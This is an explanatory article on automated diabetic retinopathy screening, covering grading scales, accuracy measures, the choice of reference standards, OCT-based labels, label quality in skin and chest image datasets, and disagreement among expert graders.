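# Machine-Learning Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy: Expert Labels, Measured Accuracy and Effects on Patients

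## Diabetic eye screening and the terms used to judge a test

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is a leading cause of visual impairment and blindness, particularly among working-age adults (Bone, *Diabetic retinopathy*, 2026). It usually causes no symptoms until it threatens sight, so many health services regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. Trained graders, who may or may not be doctors, check the photographs for early signs. Since the 2000s, researchers and companies have built software that does some or all of this grading. British documents call it ARIAS, short for automated retinal image analysis system. Developers train most of this software on photographs that experts have graded, then test it by comparing its results with more expert grades. A high score therefore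 means that the software agrees with the experts. Separate evidence is needed to show whether it finds disease in clinics that supplied none of the training photographs, and whether using it prevents sight loss.

### The disease, and why to look for it early

Over years, high blood sugar damages the small blood vessels of the retina until they block or leak. *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an external review for the UK National Screening Committee, which advises British ministers, divides the resulting disease into stages. In background retinopathy, tiny bulges called microaneurysms form in the vessel walls and may leak a little blood, usually without affecting eyesight. Pre-proliferative retinopathy brings more widespread changes and heavier bleeding. In proliferative retinopathy, so many vessels have closed that parts of the retina run short of blood,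 and new vessels grow in response. These new vessels are fragile, and their bleeding and scarring can cause a detached retina and permanent loss of vision.

Macular oedema can develop at any stage of diabetic retinopathy. The macula is the central patch of retina that gives fine vision. When vessels near it leak, fluid collects and the tissue swells, which blurs or distorts whatever the person looks at directly. British programmes grade disease in this area as maculopathy. A flat photograph does not show the thickness of the retina, so graders rely on indirect signs, chiefly exudates, the pale deposits that leaking vessels leave.

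About 589 million adults had diabetes in 2024, and roughly 30% of people with diabetes have some retinopathy, according to a 2026 review in *Retinal Physician*. In the UK in 2017, 33.8% of people with diabetes aged 12 and over had some retinopathy, but only 12.3% had a form that threatened sight, so most people who attend screening have little or no retinopathy.

Screening before symptoms appear is useful because photographs can show microaneurysms and small haemorrhages well before vision changes, the disease tends to advance over months and years, and timely treatment, such as laser treatment, reduces vision loss. Grading definitions from the NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme, last updated in December 2025, give one-year risks of progressing to proliferative disease, taken from a large American treatment trial: 6.2% at a mild stage, 11.3% at a moderate stage and 20.7% at a moderately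 severe stage. At that pace, a photograph every year or two has a fair chance of catching the change. About four in five people with moderately severe disease will not reach the proliferative stage within the year, so a positive screening result indicates raised risk rather than imminent blindness.

Blindness has fallen where diabetic eye screening programmes exist. *Teleophthalmology and retina* (2023), a review of remote eye care, attributes a 45% drop in new cases of blindness to a photographic screening programme that began in Stockholm in 1990. England started national screening in 2003, and by 2009–10 retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness in working-age adults, for the first time in at least five decades. These before-and-after records can't separate the effect of screening from that of better diabetes care over the same years, but they are a large part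 of why screening is settled policy in Britain. The open question there is who or what should grade the photographs.

### From photograph to recall or referral

In England, everyone aged 12 or over with diabetes, except women whose diabetes began in pregnancy, receives an invitation to eye screening every one or two years. A screener uses drops to widen the pupils and takes two 45-degree photographs of each eye. One is centred on the macula and the other on the optic disc, where the optic nerve enters the eyeball. Screeners in Scotland take one photograph of each eye and use drops only when a small pupil spoils the picture.

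The screener judges the quality of each photograph immediately. Under NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme guidance updated in March 2026, the centre of the macula in the macular photograph should be more than two disc-widths from the edge of the frame, and fine vessels should be visible there. If the photograph doesn't meet the standard, the screener can reposition the person, take more photographs, or try to photograph around an opacity in the eye.

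A grader then examines the images and ticks off each sign of disease on a form, and fixed rules turn the ticks into a grade. The English grades run from R0 (no retinopathy) through R1 and R2 (pre-proliferative) to R3 (proliferative). M0 means no maculopathy, M1 means maculopathy is present, and U means the images are ungradable. Eight or more blot haemorrhages are enough for R2. A group of exudates within the macular area counts as maculopathy if it covers at least half the area of the optic disc. Up to three graders may see the same images before the grade is final, and what happens to the patient depends on the worse eye.

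People with no retinopathy, or only background changes, return to routine recall every year, or every two years after two consecutive visits with no disease, as Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening*. People with lower-risk pre-proliferative disease go to a surveillance clinic, which takes new photographs every three to six months. People with active proliferative disease are referred urgently to hospital. When nobody can grade the photographs, the patient usually has a slit lamp examination, in which a clinician looks directly into the eye through a microscope.

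Referable retinopathy means disease at or above the grade at which a programme sends the person for specialist assessment, and that grade varies by country. England counts R2, R3 and M1 as referable. Scotland uses different labels, with R3 for referable background disease and R4 for proliferative disease. The first system authorised in the United States is designed to detect "more than mild" retinopathy. Two studies of how well software detects referable disease may therefore use the term for different groups of patients.

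### Counting right and wrong answers

The reference standard is the method whose answers are treated as correct when scoring a test. Older papers often call it the "gold standard". In this field, it is usually expert grading of the photographs, using either a single grade or a combination of grades. Every measure below compares the test with the reference standard, so none of them can show whether the reference standard itself was wrong.

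Suppose 10,000 people come for screening and 10% of them have the disease according to the reference standard. The software has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it gives a positive result for 90% of the people with the disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it gives a negative result for 90% of the people without it.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 900 true positives | 900 false positives | 1,800 |
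| Software negative | 100 false negatives | 8,100 true negatives | 8,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from the table's columns. The test correctly identifies 900 of the 1,000 people with the disease and 8,100 of the 9,000 without it, so both are 90%. A patient who has received a result needs the predictive values, which are calculated from the rows. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, here 900 of 1,800, or 50%. The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, here 8,100 of 8,200, or 98.8%. Half the positive results are wrong in this example because the healthy group is so much larger that 10% of it is 900 people, as many as the test correctly identifies with the disease.

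With sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp* and a share *p* of people who have the disease, the positive predictive value is

*Se* × *p* / [*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)].

If 5% of people have the disease, the same software has a positive predictive value of 32%. If 30% do, as might happen in a specialist clinic, the value is 79%. The negative predictive value changes much less, and it is high for almost any test when disease is rare. In the table, a program that called everybody healthy would be right about 90% of them. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) reported a negative predictive value of 99.8%, but about 8% of the images showed referable disease, so a program that called every image negative would have scored 92%.

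Sensitivity depends on how severe the cases are, though not directly on how common the disease is. In *The efficacy of automated "disease/no disease" grading for diabetic retinopathy*, Philip, Fleming and colleagues (2007) tested a program on 6,722 consecutive patients in north-east Scotland. It flagged 85.9% of those with mild background disease and all 28 with proliferative disease. The same program would have had a higher overall sensitivity in a sample with more advanced cases. Macdonald and colleagues point out that grading a healthy retina as background disease is unlikely to hurt anyone, while grading sight-threatening disease as healthy is likely to do considerable harm, and they want studies to report errors grade by grade. Sensitivity also depends on whether a study counts people or eyes. Philip and colleagues' figure for mild disease drops from 85.9% to 80.0% when the unit is the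 eye, since a person with disease in both eyes gives the program two chances to detect it.

Most current software gives each image a score, and somebody has to choose the operating point, the score above which the result is positive. Lowering the operating point detects more disease but causes more false alarms. If lowering it moved the software in the table to 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the software would find 50 more people with disease and wrongly flag 900 more without it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after a positive result. A false alarm takes up some minutes of a grader's time if a human checks every positive, but a specialist appointment if the result goes straight to the patient. Human graders also have operating points. Goatman, Charnley and colleagues (2011), in *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field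 Photography*, found that even senior graders working from the same images ranged from cautious to permissive.

Ungradable images, those too poor for the grader or the software to classify, don't fit in a two-by-two table. They affected 8.2% of Philip and colleagues' patients and 4.2% of the South London screening episodes that Goatman and colleagues analysed. If 500 of the 10,000 people above, including 50 with disease, had unusable photographs, an analyst who left them out would still report 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. With the same software, counting them as positive, because they will need another examination anyway, would lower the reported specificity to 85.5%, while counting them as negative would lower the reported sensitivity to 85.5%. The people left out are also unlikely to be a random sample, since the opacities that spoil photographs are themselves eye problems.

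### From hand-designed features to autonomous software

The programs of the 2000s looked for signs that people had specified in advance. The program that Philip and colleagues tested first located the optic disc, the large vessels curving around the macula, and the macula's dark centre, to check that the camera had pointed the right way. It measured the visible length of small vessels to check that the image was sharp. Then it picked out small dark spots as possible microaneurysms or haemorrhages and measured the area, shape and darkness of each to separate real lesions from false ones. Its developers used a training set of 1,067 images to build it.

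The program only had to separate patients with no disease and clear photographs from everyone else. It did this with 90.5% sensitivity and 67.4% specificity, compared with 86.5% and 95.3% for human graders doing the same first sort. Of 246 patients with referable disease, the program missed five and the human graders missed two. Its low specificity was tolerable because human graders would look again at everything it flagged, and Philip and colleagues calculated that the program would still have cut the number of manual grading episodes from 9,267 to 3,652. The national screening collaborative later requested an audit, which Fleming, Goatman and colleagues (2010) reported in *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy*. Scotland then put iGradingM, software of the same family, into routine use in 2011.

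British sources disagree about whether Scotland's software counts as machine learning. Macdonald and colleagues, setting out the National Screening Committee's approach to evidence, call it "rules-based" and place it in a branch of AI where people program the rules by hand. The committee's 2026 external review calls it "machine-learning based". The design partly fits both descriptions. People chose which features of a dark spot to measure, but the software sorts spots by those measurements using a support vector machine, a method that fits its dividing line to labelled examples. The difference matters because Macdonald and colleagues restrict their guidance to machine-learning systems and so exclude Scotland's. Anyone who follows the external review's wording could cite more than a decade of Scottish practice as experience with machine learning, although the Scottish software is of a much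 older kind than the products now on sale.

The change of method became widely known in November 2016, when Gulshan and colleagues, most of them at Google, published a deep learning system that had learned its own features from about 128,000 graded photographs, without being programmed to recognise signs such as microaneurysms. On 11 April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program for use with a particular retinal camera. The American College of Physicians notice *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) lists its two possible outputs, which are to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to screen again in 12 months. KFF Health News reported in *Software That Uses Artificial Intelligence To Screen Eyes For Diabetes Damage* (2018) that it was the first screening device the agency had authorised that needed no clinician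 to interpret the result. Such devices are called "autonomous" in this field.

By 2026 three systems had FDA clearance: LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), EyeArt and AEYE-DS. Scotland and Portugal use software for the first round of grading, and Singapore divides grading between its national system, SELENA+, and human graders. England, Wales and Northern Ireland still use only human graders. In May 2026 the UK National Screening Committee restated that it did not recommend automated grading. It also opened a consultation, running to 3 August, on new evidence that some systems match the first human grader and could go into trial use in the health service (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

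### Agreement, accuracy and benefit

The claim that such software works can mean three things. The first is that the software agrees with experts, giving the same photographs the same grades they did. The second is that it is accurate in a given population, finding most of the people who have the disease and clearing most of those who don't among the patients a particular programme serves, with that programme's cameras and share of bad photographs. The third is that using the software improves outcomes for patients.

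Experts can agree on a diagnosis and still be wrong. Gulshan and colleagues used the majority vote of ophthalmologists as their reference standard, and they acknowledge that the algorithm may do less well on subtle findings that most ophthalmologists would miss. They could not detect this weakness from their scores, because the majority vote would have labelled such images healthy. A system that is accurate in one population may also be less accurate in another. The National Screening Committee's external review found that performance varied with the manufacturer and the place of use, and that some systems may perform differently by ethnicity or age.

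An accurate test does not necessarily benefit patients. A person among the 900 true positives in the table benefits only if they attend a further appointment, receive treatment that works, and would have lost sight without it. Some would not have lost sight. Detecting disease that would never have harmed the person is called overdiagnosis, and it counts as a success in every accuracy measure. The benefit also depends on what the software replaces. If human graders would have found the same 900 people, the software detects nobody extra, though it may save a good deal of labour. In a district with no screening, the same software with the same sensitivity detects 900 additional people.

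Gulshan and colleagues did not claim this benefit. They called for further research into whether the algorithm was feasible in the clinic and "whether use of the algorithm could lead to improved care and outcomes" compared with ophthalmologists' assessments at the time. Nearly ten years later, the committee's external review, which prioritised studies from Britain and comparable countries, found that some systems met the accuracy criteria but that the effectiveness criterion was not met. The four studies of wider impact it examined, from Spain and the United States, measured outcomes such as screening rates, referrals and attendance at follow-up, but none measured vision loss or quality of life. In 2026 the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine announced in *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* that people who had AI-supported screening were almost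 twice as likely as a comparison group to attend specialist follow-up. Attendance is a process outcome, meaning a change in care, and it saves sight only for people who need treatment and get it in time.

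## Choosing the reference standard

Before researchers can score a screening program, they must define a correct answer by deciding which condition the program should find, how severe it must be, what instrument will show it and who will read the result. Recent studies have made these choices very differently. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, a 2026 Italian study, relied on one ophthalmologist and left out macular oedema because flat photographs can't show it reliably. In Liberia, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026) used two optometrists, with a retina specialist to settle their disagreements. The trial protocol *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* has graders from the English programme read the photographs, includes maculopathy, and counts an ungradable photograph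 as referable disease.

### Three scales and one patient

The most detailed scale comes from the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS), the American treatment trial that supplied the one-year risks of progression in the English guidance. Its readers examined seven overlapping fields of each retina in stereo and assigned the eye one of 13 levels. Drug trials still use the scale, but it is too slow for daily practice, according to *Characterization of Risk Profiles for Diabetic Retinopathy Progression*. In 2002 the American Academy of Ophthalmology developed the simpler, five-level International Clinical scale, mainly to help different kinds of clinicians understand one another. NHS Scotland's *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* points out that the Academy's scale assumes an ophthalmologist at a slit lamp, whereas in screening programmes non-ophthalmologists grade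 digital photographs. The English R and M grades are meant for those graders, and they grade the macula separately from the rest of the retina.

| Typical findings | ETDRS level | One-year risk of proliferative disease | International scale | England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10–15 | not given | No apparent retinopathy | R0 |
| Microaneurysms only | 20 (mild) | not given | Mild | R1 |
| A few haemorrhages or exudates as well | 35 (mild) | 6.2% | Moderate | R1 |
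| More haemorrhages, or some abnormal small vessels | 43 (moderate) | 11.3% | Moderate | R2 |
| Heavier or more widespread signs | 47 (moderately severe) | 20.7% | Moderate | R2 |
| Several severe signs together | 53 (severe) | 44.2–54.8% | Severe | R2 |
| New vessels | 61 and above | already proliferative | Proliferative | R3 |

The risks come from an interim version of the ETDRS scale, so they fit the final levels only approximately.

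The same flagged photograph can count as a true positive in an American study and a false positive in an English one, because the thresholds for referral differ. A woman with good vision might have a few microaneurysms and three blot haemorrhages in one eye, with nothing near the centre of the macula. Her eye is at ETDRS level 35. On the International scale she has moderate disease, since she has more than microaneurysms alone, and the scale's recommendation is that an ophthalmologist examine her. The English programme grades her R1M0 and invites her back in a year. The severity labels make this difference easy to miss, because level 35 is "mild" in ETDRS terms and "moderate" in International ones, as Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

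Scotland uses yet another set of thresholds. Under the August 2025 rules in *Diabetic Eye Screening Grading Scheme Guidance* (Gavin, 2025), a patient with four blot haemorrhages in the upper or lower half of the retina returns in six months. In England, a patient with four would still be graded R1, because R2 starts at eight. The rules for the macula also differ. *The English National Screening Programme for diabetic retinopathy 2003–2016* (Scanlon, 2017) lists any exudate within one disc diameter of the centre of the macula as grounds for referral. In Scotland, a patient with the same exudate and good vision is photographed again in six or twelve months instead.

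These differences are policy choices about risk. Scanlon calls the International scale's referral point "too early" for England, and explains that the programme had to choose between accepting a 6.2% and an 11.3% chance that someone told to return in a year would develop proliferative disease before then. It chose 11.3%. The English grades can't be translated exactly into ETDRS levels, because graders use two ordinary photographs and the ETDRS levels were defined on seven stereo fields. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) matches R2 to ETDRS levels 43 to 53, which would mean referring people with the 11.3% risk that the programme chose to accept.

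The reference standard also depends on who reads the photographs. Rudnicka and colleagues used the final grade from a London programme. In that programme, a more senior grader reviews every case where the first grader found disease, but only 10% of those where the first grader found none. The reference standard for most people graded as disease-free is therefore one person's reading.

### Where a grade gets its authority

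Eight blot haemorrhages matter even when a patient with R2 disease sees perfectly well, because they can signal a higher risk of proliferative disease. Evidence for this comes from the ETDRS, in which each patient had early laser treatment in one eye. Doctors watched the other eye closely and began laser treatment only if high-risk proliferative disease appeared. *Fundus photographic risk factors for progression of diabetic retinopathy* (1991) examines which signs in the first photographs of these initially untreated eyes predicted proliferative disease one, three and five years later. The best predictors were abnormal small vessels within the retina, the number of haemorrhages and microaneurysms, and veins swollen into a beaded shape. The investigators built the severity scale largely from those results.

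Later studies support the ranking. A systematic review, *Prognostic factors for the development and progression of proliferative diabetic retinopathy*, found that starting severity predicted proliferative disease in all six studies that adjusted for other risk factors. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate. In one cohort, 17% of people with minimal disease, 40% with moderate disease and 79% with severe disease developed proliferative disease within seven years.

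The absolute risks are less certain than the ranking, because diabetes care has changed since the trial. NZ Optics' *Unravelling DR progression trends* reports that, among 22,109 American adults photographed between 1999 and 2016, 2.7% of eyes worsened by two or more ETDRS steps in two years and 9.6% in five. These figures don't overturn the trial's percentages, because the cohort includes milder disease and worsening was measured differently, but they are a reason to be cautious about quoting the older percentages to patients today.

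*Risk factors for high-risk proliferative diabetic retinopathy and severe visual loss* (1998) followed the same deferred eyes to the point of severe visual loss or vitrectomy, an operation to remove the gel inside the eye. The main risk factor was having already developed high-risk proliferative disease. A grade therefore predicts sight loss indirectly, by predicting a stage that often comes before it. Some eyes lost vision before anyone saw high-risk proliferative disease. Their warning signs were poorer vision or more extensive macular oedema at the start. The ETDRS retinopathy scale doesn't grade the macula, so a low level on it offers these patients little reassurance.

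A grade is best understood as a prognostic category. It places an eye in a group whose average outcome researchers have measured, but it doesn't show which eyes in that group will lose sight. Abràmoff and colleagues connect grades to prognosis for their own software, estimating that a person at ETDRS level 35 or above has an 18.5% risk of proliferative disease within three years without treatment, compared with 1.8% or less at level 20 and below. They had to extrapolate for oedema at the centre of the macula because no randomised trial has left such patients untreated. Their estimate of about a 35% risk of moderate or worse vision loss in three years combines results from untreated patients in an older trial with results from people who had laser treatment.

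The scale also covers only damage visible in the blood vessels. *Advancing Toward a World Without Vision Loss From Diabetes*, a report of a 2024 symposium, describes work on a new staging system that would add nerve function, biochemical markers and quality of life. Its proponents still have to follow patients to learn how each new measure relates to later outcomes, as the ETDRS did for haemorrhages.

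### What a better instrument shows

If experts grade the same photographs that the software analyzes, both will miss disease that the photographs don't show. Abràmoff and colleagues measured this effect in a trial funded by the software's maker, Digital Diagnostics. Staff at eight American primary care clinics photographed patients' eyes with a handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye. Specialist photographers then took wide stereo photographs of the same eyes and scanned the macula. Readers at the Wisconsin Reading Center, which grades retinal images for clinical trials, produced two sets of grades, one from the full set of images and the other from the handheld pictures alone.

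The software had a sensitivity of 97.3% when scored against the readings of the handheld pictures, but 79.6% against those of the full set of images. Only the reference standard differed. An eye whose only lesions lay outside the handheld camera's frame counted as healthy under the narrower standard, so the software was scored as correct when it called that eye healthy. The expert readers' own readings of the handheld pictures had a sensitivity of just 67.2% against the full set. Abràmoff and colleagues conclude that the software outperforms the experts, but the readers were working at a far stricter operating point, with a specificity of 99.8% against the software's 88.4%. The comparison does show that experienced readers who had only the handheld pictures missed about a third of the diseased eyes.

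More detailed imaging may leave more patients without a reference grade. Scanlon reports an English comparison in which two-field photography found 80.2% of the disease that seven-field stereo photography found, but 15.3% of the seven-field sets were ungradable, compared with 1.5% of the two-field sets.

The choice of instrument matters most at the macula, where flat photographs show only indirect signs of oedema. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected light to make a cross-sectional scan on which a reader can measure the retina's thickness. Doctors now treat oedema that reaches the centre of the macula mainly by injecting drugs that block vessel growth and leakage. Most of the large trials of those drugs used OCT to decide who was eligible, so a scan is directly relevant to whether a patient might be offered treatment.

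Photographs and OCT scans identify quite different groups of people as having macular oedema. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), the study behind the first American authorisation, reported 29 participants with significant macular oedema on stereo photographs and 19 with centre-involved oedema on OCT, with only six in both groups. Some mismatch was inevitable because the definitions differ, but a study that used stereo photographs alone would have missed 13 of the 19 people whose scans showed swelling at the centre.

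### A label from the scan, a prediction from the photograph

Few screening programmes can afford to give everybody an optical coherence tomography scan. In *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2020) tried to get some of the scan's information from an ordinary photograph. Most of them worked at Google or at Rajavithi Hospital in Bangkok, which had eight years of records from patients with both kinds of image. For each eye, a person measured the thickness at the centre of the macula on the scan and recorded centre-involved oedema if it was at least 250 micrometres. The network learned to predict that label from the photograph alone.

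The training set contained 6,039 photographs from 4,035 patients. The test set contained another 1,033 photographs from 697 patients who were not in the training set. According to Varadarajan and colleagues' 2018 preprint, American retinal specialists graded the test photographs for hard exudates and their distance from the centre of the macula, and also gave their best clinical judgement on oedema. The OCT measurement was the reference standard for both the network and the specialists.

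The network's area under the curve was 0.89, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen eye with oedema than to one without. Guessing would give 0.5. To compare the network with the specialists, the researchers set its operating point so that its sensitivity matched the specialists'. They then repeated the comparison on 990 American photographs, with certified graders in place of the specialists.

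| | Network, Bangkok | Three specialists, Bangkok | Network, United States | Graders, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 82–85% | 57% | 55% |
| Specificity | 80% | 45–50% | 91% | 79% |
| Positive predictive value | 61% | 36–38% | 35% | 18% |

In Bangkok, the specialists diagnosed centre-involved oedema in about half the eyes that didn't have it. They were relying on exudates, which are a poor guide. Varadarajan and colleagues cite one study in which only 42% of patients with hard exudates had oedema on OCT, and another in which a third of eyes with oedema on OCT had no such signs in the photograph. A network trained to copy the specialists would have learned their false alarms too, and a test against the specialists' grades would have marked them correct. The OCT scans exposed the specialists' errors and provided more accurate labels for training the network.

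The researchers trained versions of the network on small circles cut from the photographs. A circle reaching one disc diameter from the centre of the macula was enough to bring the area under the curve above 0.85, about as good as the whole image. So the information lies near the centre of the macula, but nobody has identified the specific sign the network uses.

In absolute terms, the network did much worse on the American set, where it missed 43% of the oedema (confidence interval for sensitivity, 47% to 69%). The two test sets differed in camera, scanner, patients and definition of oedema. The American set defined it as an average thickness of at least 300 micrometres over a central zone. Oedema was present in 7.8% of the American images and 27.2% of the Bangkok images. The Bangkok patients had already been referred to a retina clinic, and the researchers had excluded treated eyes and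 several other macular conditions, so neither set resembles routine screening. The network also does not cover oedema away from the centre, some of which may benefit from laser treatment.

OCT still requires judgement. The 250-micrometre threshold was a choice, and some eyes with centre-involved oedema still see well. Scotland now sends certain patients with exudates and reduced vision for a surveillance scan, and has had to write a referral threshold for the scans too. Under Gavin's guidance, a patient with fluid at the centre of the macula has another scan in six months if the normal dip of the retina remains, and is referred to an ophthalmologist if the dip has gone.

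### Labels for skin and chest images

Dermatology researchers faced the same choice. Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, trained a network on 129,450 images covering 2,032 skin diseases. Dermatologists had labelled the images, many without a biopsy to confirm the diagnosis. In a first test, the network sorted lesions into three broad groups with 72.1% accuracy, compared with about 66% for two dermatologists. The researchers called this result inconclusive because the reference labels in that test were also dermatologists' opinions. For the main comparison, with 21 dermatologists, they used only lesions that a pathologist had examined under the microscope.

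A biopsy can settle many diagnostic questions that a photograph can't, but doctors biopsy only the lesions that worry them. A dangerous mole that looked harmless is therefore left out of the test. This is a form of partial verification, in which an earlier result decides who receives the full reference standard. A network can score well on biopsied lesions while its performance on ordinary moles in the general population remains unknown.

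In 2017, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released a collection of chest X-rays now known as ChestX-ray14. Its 112,120 images, from 30,805 patients, were too many to grade by hand, so a program searched the radiologists' written reports for 14 findings, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung, and attached them to the images as labels. The team estimated that the labels were over 90% accurate. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues used the collection to train CheXNet, and reported in *CheXNet* (2017) that it detected pneumonia at the level of radiologists. For that comparison they had four radiologists label 420 images afresh, so the text-mined labels were used to train the network but not to score it against the radiologists.

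The radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner compared the ChestX-ray14 labels with the images and found, in *Exploring Large-scale Public Medical Image Datasets* (2020), that the labels' positive predictive values were mostly 10% to 30% lower than the documentation had stated. Part of her explanation is that radiologists write reports to answer another doctor's question, often knowing the patient's history, and may leave out a finding that the ward staff already know about. Pneumonia is also diagnosed partly from clinical information, and on an X-ray it can look the same as other causes of a white patch. A program can therefore extract a report's text correctly and still produce a label that doesn't describe the image.

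Her other objection was that many of the X-rays labelled as collapsed lung showed patients who already had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. She, Dunnmon and colleagues reported in *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (2020) that a network's area under the curve for collapsed lung was 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for untreated patients, the ones a doctor needs help to find.

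Labels taken from medical records carry a similar risk. In *Diabetic Retinal Disease Characterization*, Dohm, Bahrainian and colleagues (2025) compared the severity codes that clinics had recorded with reading-centre grades of photographs from the same visits. The codes and grades agreed in 39% of cases. Reading the full clinic notes raised agreement to 59%. The sample had only 87 patients and was deliberately balanced across severity levels, so agreement could differ in an ordinary clinic. Even so, a developer who trained software on those codes would be using labels that often differ from the grades given to the photographs.

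### When the pathologist is the standard

Tissue is the most defensible of these sources to treat as the truth, but Adamson and Welch dispute even that use of it in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* (2019). They start from the common meaning of cancer, a disease that grows, spreads and can kill if left alone. A diagnosis therefore makes a prediction, but the pathologist sees only a thin slice of tissue from a single moment and judges whether its cells look like those of tumours that behave that way. This judgement is usually safe for large or invasive tumours. Pathologists often disagree about small early lesions, which screening finds in large numbers, and no further test can show who is right. Some lesions that fully meet the microscopic definition would never have harmed the patient.

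A network trained on pathologists' labels therefore learns which lesions pathologists call cancer. It may apply their threshold faster and more consistently than they do, but the labels contain no information about whether that threshold is right. Adamson and Welch worry that fast, cheap diagnosis would lead doctors to examine more tissue and diagnose more harmless lesions as cancer. They suggest asking a varied panel of pathologists to label each image and training the software to recognise a middle category of lesions on which the panel disagrees. Patients and doctors could then treat such lesions as uncertain.

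At present a patient's diagnosis can depend on which pathologist receives the slide. Software that gives the same slide the same answer every time would remove that variation, which is valuable in itself, but it would still harm patients if its threshold were in the wrong place. Expert consensus has the same limit. For *Reference Standard for Validation of Age-Related Macular Degeneration Screening Algorithms*, Domalpally, Chew and colleagues (2026) polled specialists over two rounds to agree on a common standard for another eye disease. The panel agreed on a classification and on the use of OCT, but not on how to detect pigment changes. An agreed standard makes studies comparable, which is badly needed, but a vote can't show that the agreed categories predict blindness.

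A more ambitious approach is to replace the pathologist's opinion with the patient's later outcome. Researchers have done this with some cancer labels, using follow-up to find tumours that the first reading missed. It works less well for overdiagnosis, because doctors usually remove a lesion once it has been called cancer, so nobody can observe what it would have done.

This objection is weaker for retinopathy grading than for melanoma diagnosis. The ETDRS investigators graded a group of eyes, left them untreated at first and followed them for years, so we have measurements of how ETDRS levels relate to later disease. We lack these for borderline melanoma diagnoses. The follow-up to a positive result is also less invasive, since an English R2 grade leads to more photographs or a specialist's examination, whereas a cancer diagnosis usually leads to surgery. But the objection still applies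 in part, because many people with referable retinopathy would never lose sight.

| Source of the answer | What it makes knowable | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grade of a photograph | Whether the software sees what trained people see; with ETDRS levels, the average risk of progression | Graders' time; more for stereo images and reading centres | Experts and software miss the same disease when the photograph doesn't show it |
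| Better scan, such as OCT | Disease that experts can't see in the photograph, such as thickening of the macula | Equipment, trained staff and a second test for every patient | Thresholds and machines differ; a thick retina may still see well |
| Tissue | Whether the cells look like cancer | An invasive procedure and a pathologist | Only suspicious lesions reach the microscope; appearance doesn't settle future behaviour |
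| Report text or diagnosis codes | Roughly what a clinician wrote, for very large numbers of patients | Very little per image | The writer had other purposes and other information, so the words may not describe the image |
| Later outcome | Whether the patient came to harm | Years of follow-up, with some patients lost on the way | Treatment changes the outcome and hides what would have happened without it |

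## Turning disagreeing expert grades into labels

Experts often grade the same retinal photograph differently. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs that dozens of American eye doctors had graded on the five-level International scale. Two doctors grading the same image agreed 55.4% of the time, and a doctor regrading an image agreed with their own first grade 70.7% of the time. Software needs one label per image, so researchers have to decide how to combine conflicting grades. That decision affects what the software learns and how accurate it appears in testing.

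### Why the grades differ

Experts often don't see the same lesions. Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues (2026), in *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, asked three senior retina specialists to mark four kinds of lesion on 51 photographs. For 38% of the lesions, only one specialist made a mark. All three agreed on just 10% of the microaneurysms. Some of the "microaneurysms" were dust on the camera lens, which the team recognised because the spots appeared in the same place in different patients' photographs.

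The specialists also disagreed about whether small red spots were microaneurysms or haemorrhages. When two of them marked the same spot, they agreed on which it was only 45% of the time, which is no better than chance. Two of them went through the disputed spots together and still couldn't agree. Doctors usually tell microaneurysms from haemorrhages by injecting a dye and photographing the vessels, so a colour photograph may not show enough to distinguish them. The distinction matters because a single haemorrhage can move an eye from mild to moderate on the International scale, the point at which many programmes refer people.

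Overall grades agreed much better than the marks did. When Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues applied the Canadian grading rules literally to each specialist's marks, the resulting grades had an agreement coefficient of 0.74, where 1 is perfect. When the specialists graded the photographs by eye, the coefficient was 0.92. One specialist had marked four times as many haemorrhages as the others, enough to raise the grade of 31 of 45 images with milder disease under the literal rules. Yet this specialist was the least likely of the three to overgrade by eye. Graders evidently form an overall impression rather than counting lesions. However, about three-quarters of the images showed mild disease, which left little room for large disagreements.

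Written grading rules also have gaps, and graders fill them from habit. Rovai and Rovai (2026), in *One Scale, Four Texts*, turned four published grading documents into formal rules and searched for eyes that no category covered. Under the English definitions, an eye whose only finding is a hard exudate has no retinopathy grade, because R0 requires no signs of disease and R1 includes an exudate only alongside other signs. Graders pick a sensible grade without noticing the gap, but two graders may pick different ones. Rovai and Rovai also trained classifiers on labels derived from different documents. Where the documents conflicted, each classifier's grades followed the document its labels came from.

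### Measuring agreement with kappa

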